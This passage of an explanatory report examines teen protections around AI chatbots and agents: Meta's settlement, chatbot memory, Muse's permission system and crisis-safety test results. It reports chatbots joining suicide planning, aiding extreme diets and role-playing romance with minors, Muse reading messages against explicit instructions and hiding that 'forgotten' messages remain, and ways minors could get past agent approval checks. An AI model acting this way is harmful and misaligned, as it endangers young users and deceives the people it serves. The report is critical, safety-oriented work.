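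Appealing a wrong face scan may also require users to identify themselves, which the scan itself did not. ComplexDiscovery points out that the obvious next step is to ask for a passport or driving licence. The people whom face scans misjudge most often would then have to hand over documents most often, and some of them have no suitable document. Discord's leaked photos came from this kind of appeal.

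Leaning towards the teen version is still reasonable. A 14-year-old who gets the adult version may be harmed by it and has no reason to report the mistake, whereas an adult who gets the teen version will usually notice and complain. But this argument depends on appeals being quick and requiring an ID only when other evidence isn't enough. A cap on the share of adults misclassified as teens, even a generous one such as 10%, would also stop Meta from meeting its targets just by raising the threshold.

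### What happens to the data

Critics of the settlement object that protecting minors means checking every user's age. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed more choices for families but warned of "invasive age assurance" for every user, according to Fortune (2026). EFF argues that the states should have pressed Meta to collect less data, and that adults gain no privacy protections in return for having their age checked.

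Once Meta has determined a user's age, the agreement requires it to queue for deletion the data it collected solely for that purpose, and then delete it within "a reasonable period of time", which the agreement doesn't define. Meta may keep records of which method a user went through if it needs them to detect cheating, but must delete them within 90 days once that need ends.

These rules work well for selfies and ID photos. They have less effect on age prediction, which uses posts, friend lists and photographs that Meta collected for other reasons and can keep. The rules also exempt the stated birthday and the result of the check. Meta has to keep the result, or it would have to scan Ella's face every time she opened the app, but the agreement could have limited the use of that result to safety settings.

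Under the agreement, Meta may keep data about children under 13 to train and test a model that recognises such children, but not for advertising or marketing. In return for Meta's promise to build the model, the attorneys general waived their right to sue over this use under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law on collecting data from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, the law's main enforcer, did not sign the agreement and has not waived its own right to sue.

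Meta probably could not build an accurate model of children's accounts without data from them. The weakness is that a parent cannot verify whether Meta deleted her son's posts, kept them for the model or used them for something else.

### The auditor

An independent auditor is supposed to check Meta's compliance with the settlement. The states and Meta choose the auditor together, and a committee of up to six attorney general offices receives the reports. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes the auditor as having wide access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. Meta has to write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

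Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that works on platform design, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, outsiders won't learn whether Meta missed 2% of younger teens or 6%. Publishing the yearly error rates by age band would do little to help anyone cheat, and would let parents and researchers compare Meta with other platforms.

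Meta's annual audits also end after five years, while most of its obligations last ten. Outside testing of the age methods is a separate annual duty, but nobody has to audit the rest of the agreement after the fifth year.

### Does a chat with Meta AI count as messaging?

The agreement covers Facebook and Instagram. Its definition of covered platforms excludes direct messaging and Meta's other existing products, so it doesn't cover WhatsApp or the separate Meta AI app. Messaging within Facebook and Instagram stays open at night and doesn't count toward the two hours.

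Teens can still use the Meta AI assistant, although Meta has paused their access to AI characters. On Instagram, the assistant appears in the search bar and the message inbox. Suppose Ella wakes at 1am, worried about a friend. The night block should stop her from asking Meta AI through the search bar, which is not a messaging feature. But if Meta counts inbox conversations with the assistant as messaging, she could ask the same question there and keep talking until morning.

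The text of the exemption supports this reading, because a chat with Meta AI sits in the inbox and looks like any other conversation. But another provision requires Meta to restrict messaging during a block so that teens can't use it to reach the app's wider features. A state could argue that an assistant that answers questions, finds posts and makes images is one of those features.

The purpose of the exemption also counts against extending it to chatbots. Meta says that it left out direct messages "to allow teens to stay connected with friends and family". Zweifel-Keegan adds that the exemption lets teens keep the support of their peers, or a way to call for help, at night. A conversation with Meta AI doesn't connect Ella with friends or family. But it might give her a helpline number at 1am, which a complete block would prevent. Meta could keep a limited version of the assistant available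 at night that offers crisis contacts and suggests continuing in the morning.

Meta's announcement of the agreement doesn't mention AI chats. Once the night block is running, anyone with a teen test account can check whether it covers these chats by writing to Meta AI after midnight. Testers should also check whether time with Meta AI counts toward the two-hour allowance, and whether a parent's report includes it as messaging time.

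The agreement contains little about AI elsewhere too. The conduct of listed competitors could trigger the stricter limits. A new platform may be added to that list if it becomes popular with teens, but a product that is mainly an AI chatbot cannot be. Even if every rival social network adopted the one-hour limit, a teen could still spend the whole evening on a companion app.

### The claims that remain, and New Mexico

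The agreement lets the states pursue claims arising from other investigations of Meta that Colorado's attorney general listed in a letter of 25 August. The letter is not attached to the judgment, but chatbots are a plausible subject. Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, quote the attorney general, Phil Weiser, as saying on the day of the settlement that "AI chatbots pose a comparable concern". He was speaking about chatbots in general, so the remark doesn't establish that the letter covers Meta's chatbots.

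The settlement also does not cover private claims. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC, a privacy research group. ComplexDiscovery notes that plaintiffs in those cases may seek the records Meta produces for the auditor, which could reveal some error rates despite the confidentiality.

New Mexico took Meta to court on its own and won a judgment of nearly $1 billion in August 2026. That is more than $400 for each of the state's roughly 2.1 million residents, while California will receive at most about $54 per resident from the settlement. In a briefing for state legislators, the New Mexico Department of Justice presented the verdict as a blueprint for other states and asked for a law requiring age verification, "not just a court order". This wording suggests that the court's remedies already include age checks.

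New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the multistate settlement weaker than what his state had obtained, Fortune reported. Weiser said its terms went "well beyond what any court has ordered", according to Ortutay, Chan and Paul. Each was praising his own result, and Weiser was also running for governor. Torrez is plainly right about money per resident. Weiser has a better case on the rules for teens, because the settlement sets error limits by age band and applies in 47 states. Meta has also agreed to the settlement, whereas a company can appeal a judgment it lost.

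## What does the chatbot remember, and what can it do for the user?

When the sarcastic older brother character asks Ella on Monday about Thursday's quarrel, the platform has saved information from Thursday and given it to the model. The platform could have saved that information in several places, and deleting it from one may not delete it from the others.

### Layers of memory

The simplest form of memory is the current conversation, which lets the model refer to what Ella wrote five minutes ago. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the oldest messages in a very long chat may drop out.

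Saved facts last longer. Software picks out details that seem useful, such as "has fallen out with Noor", and adds them to later conversations. A platform can also keep whole chats and search them. If Ella writes that nobody sat with her at lunch, the search may retrieve Thursday's messages about Noor even if the software never saved a fact about her. Finally, a social platform has profile data, such as Ella's age, her town and the videos she watches.

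If Ella clears Thursday's chat, the saved fact about Noor may remain, and a search may still find the chat if she deletes only the saved fact.

Meta AI uses several of these layers. In January 2025 Meta announced that the assistant could save details from one-to-one chats and use profile data such as a user's home location. Meta said users could delete what the assistant had saved. TechSpot reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had asked why the company's chatbots couldn't use profile data to make conversations more personal. In tests with teen accounts, Meta AI brought harmful topics from earlier chats back into later ones. It isn't clear whether Meta now limits memory more for teens than for adults.

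My AI receives age and location data, and Snap stores the chatbot's conversations, which users can clear. It is unclear whether Snap also keeps a separate list of facts about each user.

On Character.AI, adults can pin messages they want a character to remember. Minors can no longer have open-ended chats there, so the main question for them is what happens to their old conversations. One Character.AI user quoted by Namvarpour and colleagues thought they had only hidden a conversation, then found most of their older chats missing. A ChatGPT user worried instead that the company might keep some data even with chat history turned off.

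### Muse's notes on other people

Muse, Meta's agent for adults, has the best-documented memory, because users can open the files it writes. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined its internal instructions. Every hour, Muse updates pages about the user and people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read. These pages cover how people met, what they argue about and the "tensions and alliances" in the user's social group. Each night, Muse also reviews the day's conversations and tries to infer goals the user hasn't mentioned.

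Meta did not dispute these findings. A spokesperson told TIME that Muse remembers what matters to users, including information about others that they choose to share.

Ella is too young to use Muse, but her uncle uses it. If her mother emails him about Ella's trouble at school, his agent may start a page about Ella. She can't see the page, and only her uncle can tell Muse to forget it. TechRadar describes always-on microphones and ambient recording, so Muse may also pick up children's voices at home. TIME examined Muse's instructions, so its findings don't show how many of Muse's pages about people describe minors. Meta could limit notes about people who are probably minors to practical facts, such as a nephew's nut allergy before a birthday dinner.

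When a user gives the "forget" command, the message that contained the information may stay in the chat, and Muse is instructed not to point this out. A user who asks an agent to forget a niece's diagnosis would reasonably expect the message to be deleted too.

### When the account or the user's age changes

A platform has to decide what carries over when Ella opens another account, shares a tablet or has a birthday. The table gives a reasonable rule for each case.

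| Case | Protections | Memory | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teen opens a second account | Carry over once the platform matches the accounts | Stays on the first account unless she moves it | Starts afresh |
| A teen shares a tablet with a sibling | Follow each person's account | Never passes between their accounts | Separate for each sibling |
| A teen turns 18 | End, but adult features stay off until she turns them on | She chooses what to keep | Keeps its teen rules until she changes them |
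| The platform finds that a supposed adult is a teen | Apply at once | Frozen, but she can read, save or delete it | Adult content stops at once, and the rest ends with notice |

Ella may have opened her second account to ask questions she doesn't want connected to her first. If the chatbot on the second account mentioned Noor, Ella would learn that the platform had linked the accounts, and so would anyone else who saw her screen. Some users do want continuity between accounts, such as one of the Reddit users, who moved old conversations into another account to carry on with the same characters. A transfer button would allow this without imposing it on everyone.

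On a shared tablet, the rule works only if each sibling has their own account. If Ella and her 11-year-old brother use one login, the platform can't separate what they write, and he may get a reply that draws on her conversations. A temporary chat that saves nothing would help, and so would an option to turn off memory for the whole device.

Turning 18 can change what the platform does with old conversations. Meta's 2023 promise on targeted ads covers only teens, so once Ella is an adult, Meta could use her chats from when she was 15 for advertising unless it keeps them separate. The older brother character she has confided in since she was 14 also shouldn't become flirtatious when she turns 18, even if adult settings allow romance.

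The last case is the hardest because the platform may be wrong. If it decides that a 25-year-old is 16 and deletes two years of her conversations, a successful appeal would restore her settings but not her chats, so freezing the chats is safer than deleting them. Losing an account can also cost money. Meta warns users of its virtual reality headsets that they could lose their account, apps and in-app purchases if they stay in the wrong account for their age.

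### Should a warning sign follow the person?

These rules assume that a user's protections should apply on all her accounts, while the chatbot should remember intimate details only in the conversation where she shared them. Ella is 14 on every account, so her age is relevant on all of them, but what she told one character about Noor is relevant only to that conversation, and she may have good reasons to keep it there.

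Matching errors are another reason to carry over protections but not memories between linked accounts. Suppose software links 100,000 pairs of accounts and 2% of the links are wrong (both numbers are invented). Carrying over protections would give up to 2,000 people teen settings because of someone else's age, which they could appeal. Carrying over memories as well could show up to 2,000 people details from another person's private chats, and an appeal could not reverse that disclosure.

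But forgetting can be dangerous. Suppose Ella tells the chatbot on her first account that she wants to die, and the next evening asks on her second account how many painkillers are too many. The question alone could come from someone with a headache who is being careful. Together with the earlier message, it suggests an emergency, which a chatbot without access to that message may miss.

A platform could deal with this by carrying over a temporary safety marker instead of the conversation. For perhaps 30 days, the marker would make the chatbot handle questions about overdoses more cautiously and offer a crisis line sooner, but the model wouldn't receive Ella's words. This would also keep the chatbot from bringing up her suicidal thoughts when she asks about homework. That is a real danger, since Meta AI returned to harmful topics in tests.

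The marker has drawbacks too. If the platform wrongly matches Ella's account with her brother's, he may get a helpline number that makes no sense to him. A teen who learns that a disclosure leaves a marker may stop disclosing. If Ella deletes the conversation, the platform should probably keep the marker until it expires, since people in a crisis may hide the evidence, but it should tell her that it is doing so. There is little evidence about how long a marker should last or whether it would prevent harm.

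Platforms can reduce the need for the marker by answering every teen's question about a dangerous dose with care and a crisis contact. Even then, the marker would help if the platform still misclassifies Ella's account as an adult's.

### Controls over a stored relationship

Namvarpour and colleagues argue that companion services need a layer of software around the model, which they call a "companion harness". It would decide which memories the model receives, what it may do and which checks a reply must pass. Users would have several controls over it:

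- **Inspect and correct:** They could see what the system has recorded about them, why it kept each item, and fix mistakes.
- **Delete or reset:** They could remove a single memory or a larger part of the relationship's history.
- **Pause:** They could stop new conversations and outside actions without losing any data.
- **Export and transfer:** They could take their history elsewhere, or choose which memories carry over to a new model.
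- **End:** They could leave without a character acting hurt. The software would check farewells for guilt or claims that the character will suffer.

The evidence for these proposals is mainly users' reports of problems. One user repeatedly reminded a character of details it kept forgetting. Another said a character seemed upset whenever they mentioned going away for a while. The researchers placed 584 of their 3,930 posts, about 15%, under a theme that covers updates, subscriptions, filters, data practices and technical failures. These posts show a need for better controls but not that the proposed ones work, and the researchers have not tested the harness with users. They suggest comparing companions with and without it, and comparing user-controlled memory with platform-controlled memory.

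The case is strongest for letting users correct and delete what the chatbot remembers, because these controls address failures that users describe and are unlikely to make anyone more dependent. The case for letting users transfer those memories is less certain. The researchers warn that owning a companion's memory might deepen attachment or make a loss feel more personal. A teen could also use an export to rebuild a character on a service with weaker protections.

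### Distress when a character changes or disappears

Users in the study described changes to a character in terms of grief. One compared an update to an unwanted breakup. Another wanted a character's familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation back. One user considered recreating a character on another service but expected that it wouldn't feel like the same companion.

This can happen with a general chatbot too. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed an older one, GPT-4o, from the standard menu. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o's personality, and after a backlash OpenAI restored the model for paying users.

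Age limits also caused distress. One user said an app had helped them manage their mental health until they lost access because they were a minor. Others accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing the comfort and creative writing too.

The posts don't show how long such distress lasts, and it doesn't prove that the restriction was a mistake. A teen may miss a character badly for a week but sleep better a month later. Still, the distress is a good reason for platforms to give notice, let users save their conversations and suggest people they can talk to. Platforms should stop sexual conversations with minors immediately, but they can give a few weeks' warning before removing a character that helps a teen write fantasy stories.

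### What Muse can reach

An agent adds a further problem because it can act on what it remembers. Meta kept Muse's minimum age at 18 when it launched the agent in the UK in late November (Cole, 2026, *Meta Launches Muse in UK With 18-and-Over Access*).

On 24 November Meta also began adding Muse to Instagram's direct messages in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan and Singapore. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta Brings Muse Into Instagram DMs* that it appears there as an ordinary chat thread. This puts an agent for adults inside an app that many teens use. If Muse relies on Instagram's record of a user's age, any teen recorded as an adult could open it, including Ella on her second account. Meta didn't explain in its launch announcement how it checks that Muse's users are adults.

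People can connect Muse to apps for email, calendars, payments, health, shopping and smart homes, according to ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*. Meta (2026) said that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for the user, and that it keeps working after the user closes the app. Muse can also call customer service, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

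### Who approves an action

Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, effectively a separate computer in Meta's cloud. When Muse proposes an action online, another program, Sentinel, allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that users can let Muse read from a service without letting it make changes, and can limit a permission to one task, purchase or period of time. Muse can carry out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised without asking again. Meta also gives users a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

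Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving them by reflex. Techlicious cites Anthropic's finding that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests probably deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. A better test would include some requests that differ from what the user asked for, such as buying six tickets instead of two, and count how many people approve them.

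Permissions also fail if the agent ignores them. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) reported that Muse read messages on a Mac and uploaded them to its cloud despite explicit instructions not to.

### A minor with an adult's agent

Suppose Ella opens Muse on her second account, or on her mother's unlocked phone, and asks it to order a vape. Muse finds a shop, fills in the form and asks for approval before paying, and Ella approves. The confirmation step worked as Meta designed it, to protect users from an agent's mistakes. But it doesn't enforce the age limit, because the person approving the purchase is the one the limit should stop.

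The agent could also weaken the shop's own checks. If the form asks for a date of birth, Muse might enter the false one from Ella's account. Muse can pay with a single-use card number, which protects the buyer's real card but gives the seller little information about the buyer. Some companies treat a card as evidence of age. Meta itself accepts a debit or credit card as one way for headset users aged 13 or older to confirm that they have the right account for their age.

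An agent should never be able to do anything its user isn't allowed to do. Sentinel could enforce this by blocking age-restricted purchases and adults-only sign-ups unless the platform has good evidence that the user is an adult. On a shared phone, a fingerprint check before each purchase would confirm that the account's owner is approving it. These measures would inconvenience adults somewhat, but less than asking them to approve every small step.

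### An adult's agent writing to a minor

Someone else's agent could also contact Ella. Meta uses AI to estimate ages partly to stop unknown adults from messaging teens. Instagram can apply the same rule to an agent that writes from an adult's account. But the rule doesn't cover an agent that sends an email, and the email provider may not know that Ella is 14.

The rule also doesn't cover adults a teen knows. Suppose Ella's swimming coach asks an agent to tell the team that practice has moved to six. Ella replies that she can't come because she keeps fainting. If the agent answers "See you next week!", the coach may not find out for days. The agent should immediately pass a reply like this on to the coach instead of answering it.

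An adult who wants to groom minors could use an agent to keep up friendly conversations with 30 teens. This would take a person a great deal of time, but an agent with a good memory could do much of the work, including asking each teen about last week's exam. Asking the user to approve each message wouldn't help, because the adult would approve them all.

Platforms could label messages that an agent wrote and require separate approval for each message to a recognised minor. They could also count an agent's messages towards the limits on its owner's account, so that an adult who suddenly contacts dozens of teens attracts attention even if the agent wrote the messages.

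Meta plans a version of Muse that encrypts the user's data and conversations with a key only the user holds. This would protect an adult's medical records from Meta's staff, but it would also stop Meta from checking a user's data and conversations for signs of grooming. The company would have to rely more on teens' reports and on patterns it can see without decrypting anything, such as how many minors an account contacts.

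The safeguards in Meta's launch announcement concern the user's own data, passwords and money. None of them refers to the ages of the people Muse contacts. Researchers could use a few adult accounts to ask Muse to contact test accounts registered to teens through each service it can use, and record whether Sentinel blocks each message, asks for approval or lets it through.

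## What may the chatbot say to a young user?

Teens mostly use chatbots for information, schoolwork and fun, so for most of them what a chatbot says matters more than any action an agent could take. A platform can control what the chatbot says at several stages, from writing a policy months in advance to having a person review the conversation afterwards.

### Seven points of control

The company first writes an internal policy that defines acceptable and unacceptable replies, usually with examples. Staff and contractors then train the model to follow it, for instance by rating sample replies so that the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

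When Ella, the fictional 14-year-old, opens a chat, the platform adds instructions for her age group, such as a rule against flirting, to the text the model receives. Separate programs called filters check her message before the model receives it and the reply before she sees it. The platform can also limit which characters she can talk to. It might hide a character whose creator described him as a jealous boyfriend, or offer teens only characters that discuss sports and schoolwork.

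Some messages need more than a suitable reply. If a young user writes that she wants to hurt herself, crisis routing can show her a helpline number or pass the conversation to a different model. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it would redirect the most distressing ChatGPT conversations to more capable models, according to AP News' *OpenAI and Meta say they're fixing AI chatbots* (2025). A human reviewer can also read a flagged conversation and decide whether to alert someone.

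Combining several controls may prevent fewer failures than expected, because the filter may miss the same replies that training fails to prevent. A suggestive reply without any explicit words, for example, may be difficult for both. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1,000 messages from teens invite a romantic reply and training prevents 90% of those replies. If the filter catches 90% of the remaining 100, ten reach a teen. But if half of the 100 are suggestive without explicit words, and the filter catches none of those and 90% of the rest, 55 reach a teen.

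An early mistake can also disable the later controls. If the policy allows flirting with 14-year-olds, trainers may reward it, engineers have no reason to filter it, and reviewers may mark it as acceptable. A wrong age on record, as on Ella's second account, switches off the teen instructions, filters and persona limits.

### Meta's rules on romance with minors

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots, some using celebrities' voices, had taken part in sexual role-play with test accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests contrived but restricted such role-play for minors' accounts.

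Reuters then obtained the written policy, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, and reported in August 2025 that it allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, said the examples in question were errors that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked.

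Trainers and testers rely on examples, so anyone who followed the bad ones would have treated a flirtatious reply to a 13-year-old as correct, even if those few examples had survived by accident in such a long document. The document doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots sent such replies, but it suggests one reason the later controls might not have stopped them.

Meta soon announced interim changes. Its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp would avoid simulating sexual attraction in conversations with minors, and would refer young users to experts instead of discussing self-harm directly, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

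### Common Sense Media's tests

Common Sense Media (2025) published a risk assessment of Meta AI on 28 August 2025, two weeks after the Reuters report. Testers used accounts with teen ages on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the Meta AI app. They talked to both the assistant and the characters, following a standard test plan that covered sensitive topics such as self-harm, eating disorders, drugs and sex.

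Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* describes failures at nearly every point of control. Testers said outright that they were harming themselves and received no crisis resources, although Meta AI provided them in other conversations. It joined in planning a joint suicide. It also helped plan an extreme diet and recommended weight-loss influencers to testers who had described symptoms of an eating disorder. Some characters started role-play about drugs without being asked.

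Common Sense found that Meta's filters for sexual content worked much better than they had before the company's earlier fixes, but still let some explicit role-play through. They also missed a tester's description of a teacher grooming a pupil, because it contained none of the explicit language that usually triggers a filter. A girl describing this to a chatbot may not know that language, but she needs the chatbot to recognise what is happening.

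Common Sense concluded that nobody under 18 should use Meta AI. Meta told the Washington Post that it doesn't permit content that encourages suicide or eating disorders, and that it was working on the problems.

The assessment gives examples but not the number of conversations, so it can't show how often Meta AI failed. Some failures came after testers had steered the conversation. The disclosures of self-harm that Meta AI missed are the strongest evidence, because a teen in trouble could write the same thing without trying to trick the chatbot.

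These results are also more than a year old and predate most of Meta's changes. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), more than 75 clinicians who specialise in teen mental health judged the newer version's replies to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm. Meta didn't say how many of the replies the clinicians considered appropriate. An outside group could measure any improvement by sending the 2025 prompts from new teen accounts, perhaps 50 times each because the replies vary, and publishing the share of failures.

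### A film rating for conversations

Since October 2025, Meta's default standard has been that its AI's replies to teens should be acceptable in a film rated for ages 13 and over. Under this standard, Meta trains the assistant not to have sexual or romantic conversations with teens or give them recipes for alcoholic drinks. Parents can choose a stricter setting that makes the assistant decline a broader range of prompts.

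Meta originally compared the standard to the PG-13 rating. After an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, which runs the American rating system, the company added a note that the association did not help write the standard and does not endorse it. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) says the company drew on the association's public guidelines and on feedback from parents.

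Parents know roughly what such a film contains, so the standard is easy to explain. But raters can watch a whole film before its release, whereas a chatbot writes each conversation as it happens. A film also doesn't talk to the viewer. A scene in which a man tells his girlfriend he can't live without her would suit most 13-year-olds, but a chatbot character that writes the same words to Ella is telling her that she is responsible for its survival.

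Film ratings are also a poor guide to how a chatbot should answer health questions. Few films for teenagers explain how to use a condom, yet a 15-year-old may need to know. A better standard would separate three things that a film rating combines: what the chatbot may explain, what it may act out with the user, and what it may help the user do. The chatbot could then explain contraception to a 15-year-old girl but refuse to role-play as her boyfriend.

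### The pause on characters

In October 2025, Meta said that teens could talk only to a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. In January 2026, it paused their access to all characters while it built a new version, but teens could still use the assistant.

Meta spokesperson Sophie Vogel said the company paused teens' access to its AI characters to avoid building parental controls twice, once for the current characters and once for their replacements (LatestLY, *Meta to Temporarily Pause AI Character Access for Teens*). Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*, pointed out that the announcement came days before a trial in New Mexico over whether Meta's platforms had exposed children to sexual exploitation. Both the engineering work and the trial could have influenced the decision. Avoiding duplicate work explains why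 Meta didn't add controls to the old characters, but not why teens had to lose access before the new ones were ready.

Diallo reported that the planned characters would also stick to education, sport and hobbies. Meta had already announced those limits in October, so the main change it has described is the parental controls.

Meta gave no date for the characters' return, and they had probably not returned for teens by autumn 2026. Meta's notice of the pause was still in place that July, and the teen safeguards it announced in July and October were for the assistant.

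The pause removed the feature with the most obvious romantic risks, but the assistant runs on the same kind of technology and can also play a role if a user asks. Common Sense had rated both the feature and the assistant unacceptable for teens. Limits on personas offer little protection if Ella can type "pretend you're my boyfriend" to the assistant, so its training and filters have to recognise a persona she supplies herself.

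### The New Mexico case

Internal documents in the New Mexico case became public in January 2026. Reuters reported that they included warnings from Meta's safety staff about romantic chatbots. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively.

*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's 6 August ruling, cites Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation. He testified about how adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualised interactions, and about the dangers to users under 18. This finding supports the claim that users could get sexualised replies, but it doesn't show how many minors did.

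A New Mexico judge ordered stronger safeguards to keep users under 18 out of romantic or sexualised exchanges with Meta's chatbots, according to AskFuzz's *Meta faces $567M penalty over teen mental health harms*, which cites Reuters. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the order covers only minors in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and that Meta said it would appeal.

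### When a chat suggests danger

In July 2026 Meta described how it handles teens' conversations about suicide and self-harm. The assistant gives the teen a crisis helpline and encourages them to talk to a trusted adult. A separate AI system looks for signs of risk, including subtle ones. If it flags a chat, a person reviews it before Meta alerts a supervising parent. When the teen's intent is unclear, Meta sends the alert anyway.

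The company might want a person to check each alert, because most alerts could be false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that teens have 10 million conversations a week and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, involve a real risk. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 9,000 real cases and 99,900 false ones, so about one alert in 12 would be justified. If each review took five minutes, the company would need about 227 reviewers working 40 hours a week.

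Human review protects families from many false alarms, but it takes time and lets a stranger read a private conversation. It also can't find cases the detector missed. In this example, reviewers would never see the conversations of 1,000 teens at risk, so the assistant's own reply would be their only safeguard.

The alerts also depend on parental supervision, so a teen whose parents haven't set it up gets only the helpline and the advice. Meta was building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or teen seemed to be at imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 referrals worldwide in 2025.

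Fairplay, an American group that campaigns against marketing to children, thought Meta's alerts to parents addressed the wrong problem. In its *Statement on Meta AI Teen Self-Harm Alerts to Supervising Parents* (2026), Fairplay argued that a company serious about preventing suicide would stop designing chatbots "to maximize engagement". Meta could make that change and still send the alerts. A less compelling chatbot might prevent some harm, but a teen may arrive in a crisis unrelated to the chatbot.

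### An evaluation of eight chatbots in a crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares companion apps with general chatbots. Researchers from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, published it in October 2026. They used a language model to play six people in distress, including a teenage boy, a teenage girl and an elderly widow. In half of the conversations the person had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and in the other half they had an explicit plan.

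Each simulated person exchanged 20 rounds of messages with the public version of a chatbot. The researchers tested Replika, four general chatbots and three Character.AI personas that all ran on the same model. They kept ten conversations for each combination of chatbot, person and stage, 960 in total.

Another model, GPT-5.4, then scored every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as agreeing that the person's situation was hopeless or helping with a plan, and seven protective ones, such as giving a crisis contact. A single reply could receive several harmful flags. The researchers counted a conversation as high-intensity harm if it received at least five in total.

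| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 performed best, averaging 2.1 and 1.4 flags, compared with 15.1 for the companion apps. Even so, each received at least one flag in nearly half of its conversations.

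Some chatbots became safer when the danger was explicit, and others became worse. GPT-5.5's rate of high-intensity harm fell from 23% to 10% once the person had a plan, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average number of flags rose from 6 to 18.

Recognising a crisis didn't guarantee a safe response. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations and received five or more flags in about the same share. If a company tests only whether its chatbot recognises suicidal messages, the chatbot could score well even though its replies make things worse.

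In the conversations without a plan, companion apps averaged 10.6 flags for the two teenagers, and general chatbots averaged 4.2. Character.AI had barred minors from open-ended chat months earlier, so its results presumably apply to teens it misclassifies as adults.

### How far to trust the scores

Six outside experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours and mostly agreed with them, but their review didn't test whether GPT-5.4 applied the definitions correctly to the conversations. Two of the experts disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", and the researchers then revised that definition and some others. In the companion apps, substituting professional care also increased the most when the person had a plan, from 2.0 to 5.8 flags per conversation.

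The judge and GPT-5.5 both come from OpenAI, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a single judge may be biased towards some companies' products. But Claude, made by another company, scored best, and the gap between 10% and 92.5% is too large for mild favouritism to explain. Having clinicians and a second company's model score a sample would resolve most of the doubt.

The simulated people wrote as users in Singapore, some of them in Singlish, a local variety of English that some chatbots may handle less well. A model playing a suicidal 15-year-old may also keep talking when a real one would close the app. The percentages are therefore best used to compare chatbots under the same conditions, not to predict how many real conversations go wrong.

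Of the tested chatbots, only Grok also appears in the feed of a large social network. The study did not include Meta AI or My AI, and their performance can't be inferred from Grok's.

### Why the product matters as well as the model

Testing a model alone would not reveal safety differences between products that use it. Suppose two companies license the same model. One instructs it to stay in character whatever the user writes, and the other adds crisis routing. If a young user writes "I won't be around tomorrow", the first product may continue a fantasy scene, while the second stops the scene and asks whether the user is safe.

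The Singapore study is consistent with this. Companion apps gave far fewer crisis referrals than general chatbots when the person had suicidal thoughts but no plan (5.4% coverage against 82.9%). A company can add a helpline message without retraining its model, so a gap of that size suggests that some products lack a safeguard that is fairly easy to add. But the researchers state that their data can't separate the effects of training, instructions and other parts of the product.

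The three Character.AI personas used the same model with different instructions, and their rates of high-intensity harm were close, from 85% to 92.5%. The cause is therefore probably something they shared, either the model itself or the platform's general instructions and filters. The "Therapist" had the highest rate, which is a particular concern because a teen in distress might choose that persona for help.

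Researchers could separate the causes by running one model with the product's instructions, filters and crisis routing, then removing them one at a time. Outsiders usually can't do this because they lack access to a company's instructions. The companies could run this test, and a regulator could ask them for the results.

### Designs that encourage attachment

A product's screens and notifications also affect users, and testing only the chatbot's replies would miss them. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five widely used companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script in each app, first while signing up, then as a free user and finally as a subscriber. Two researchers then independently annotated recordings of the free and subscriber stages.

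They looked for dark patterns, designs that benefit a company at the user's expense by manipulating the user's choices or information. They counted 87 cases of unclear, missing or misleading information, 100 of manipulated choices, and 89 others. A typical example was a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" for declining. All five apps also used their own virtual currency, which makes it harder for users to see how much real money they are spending.

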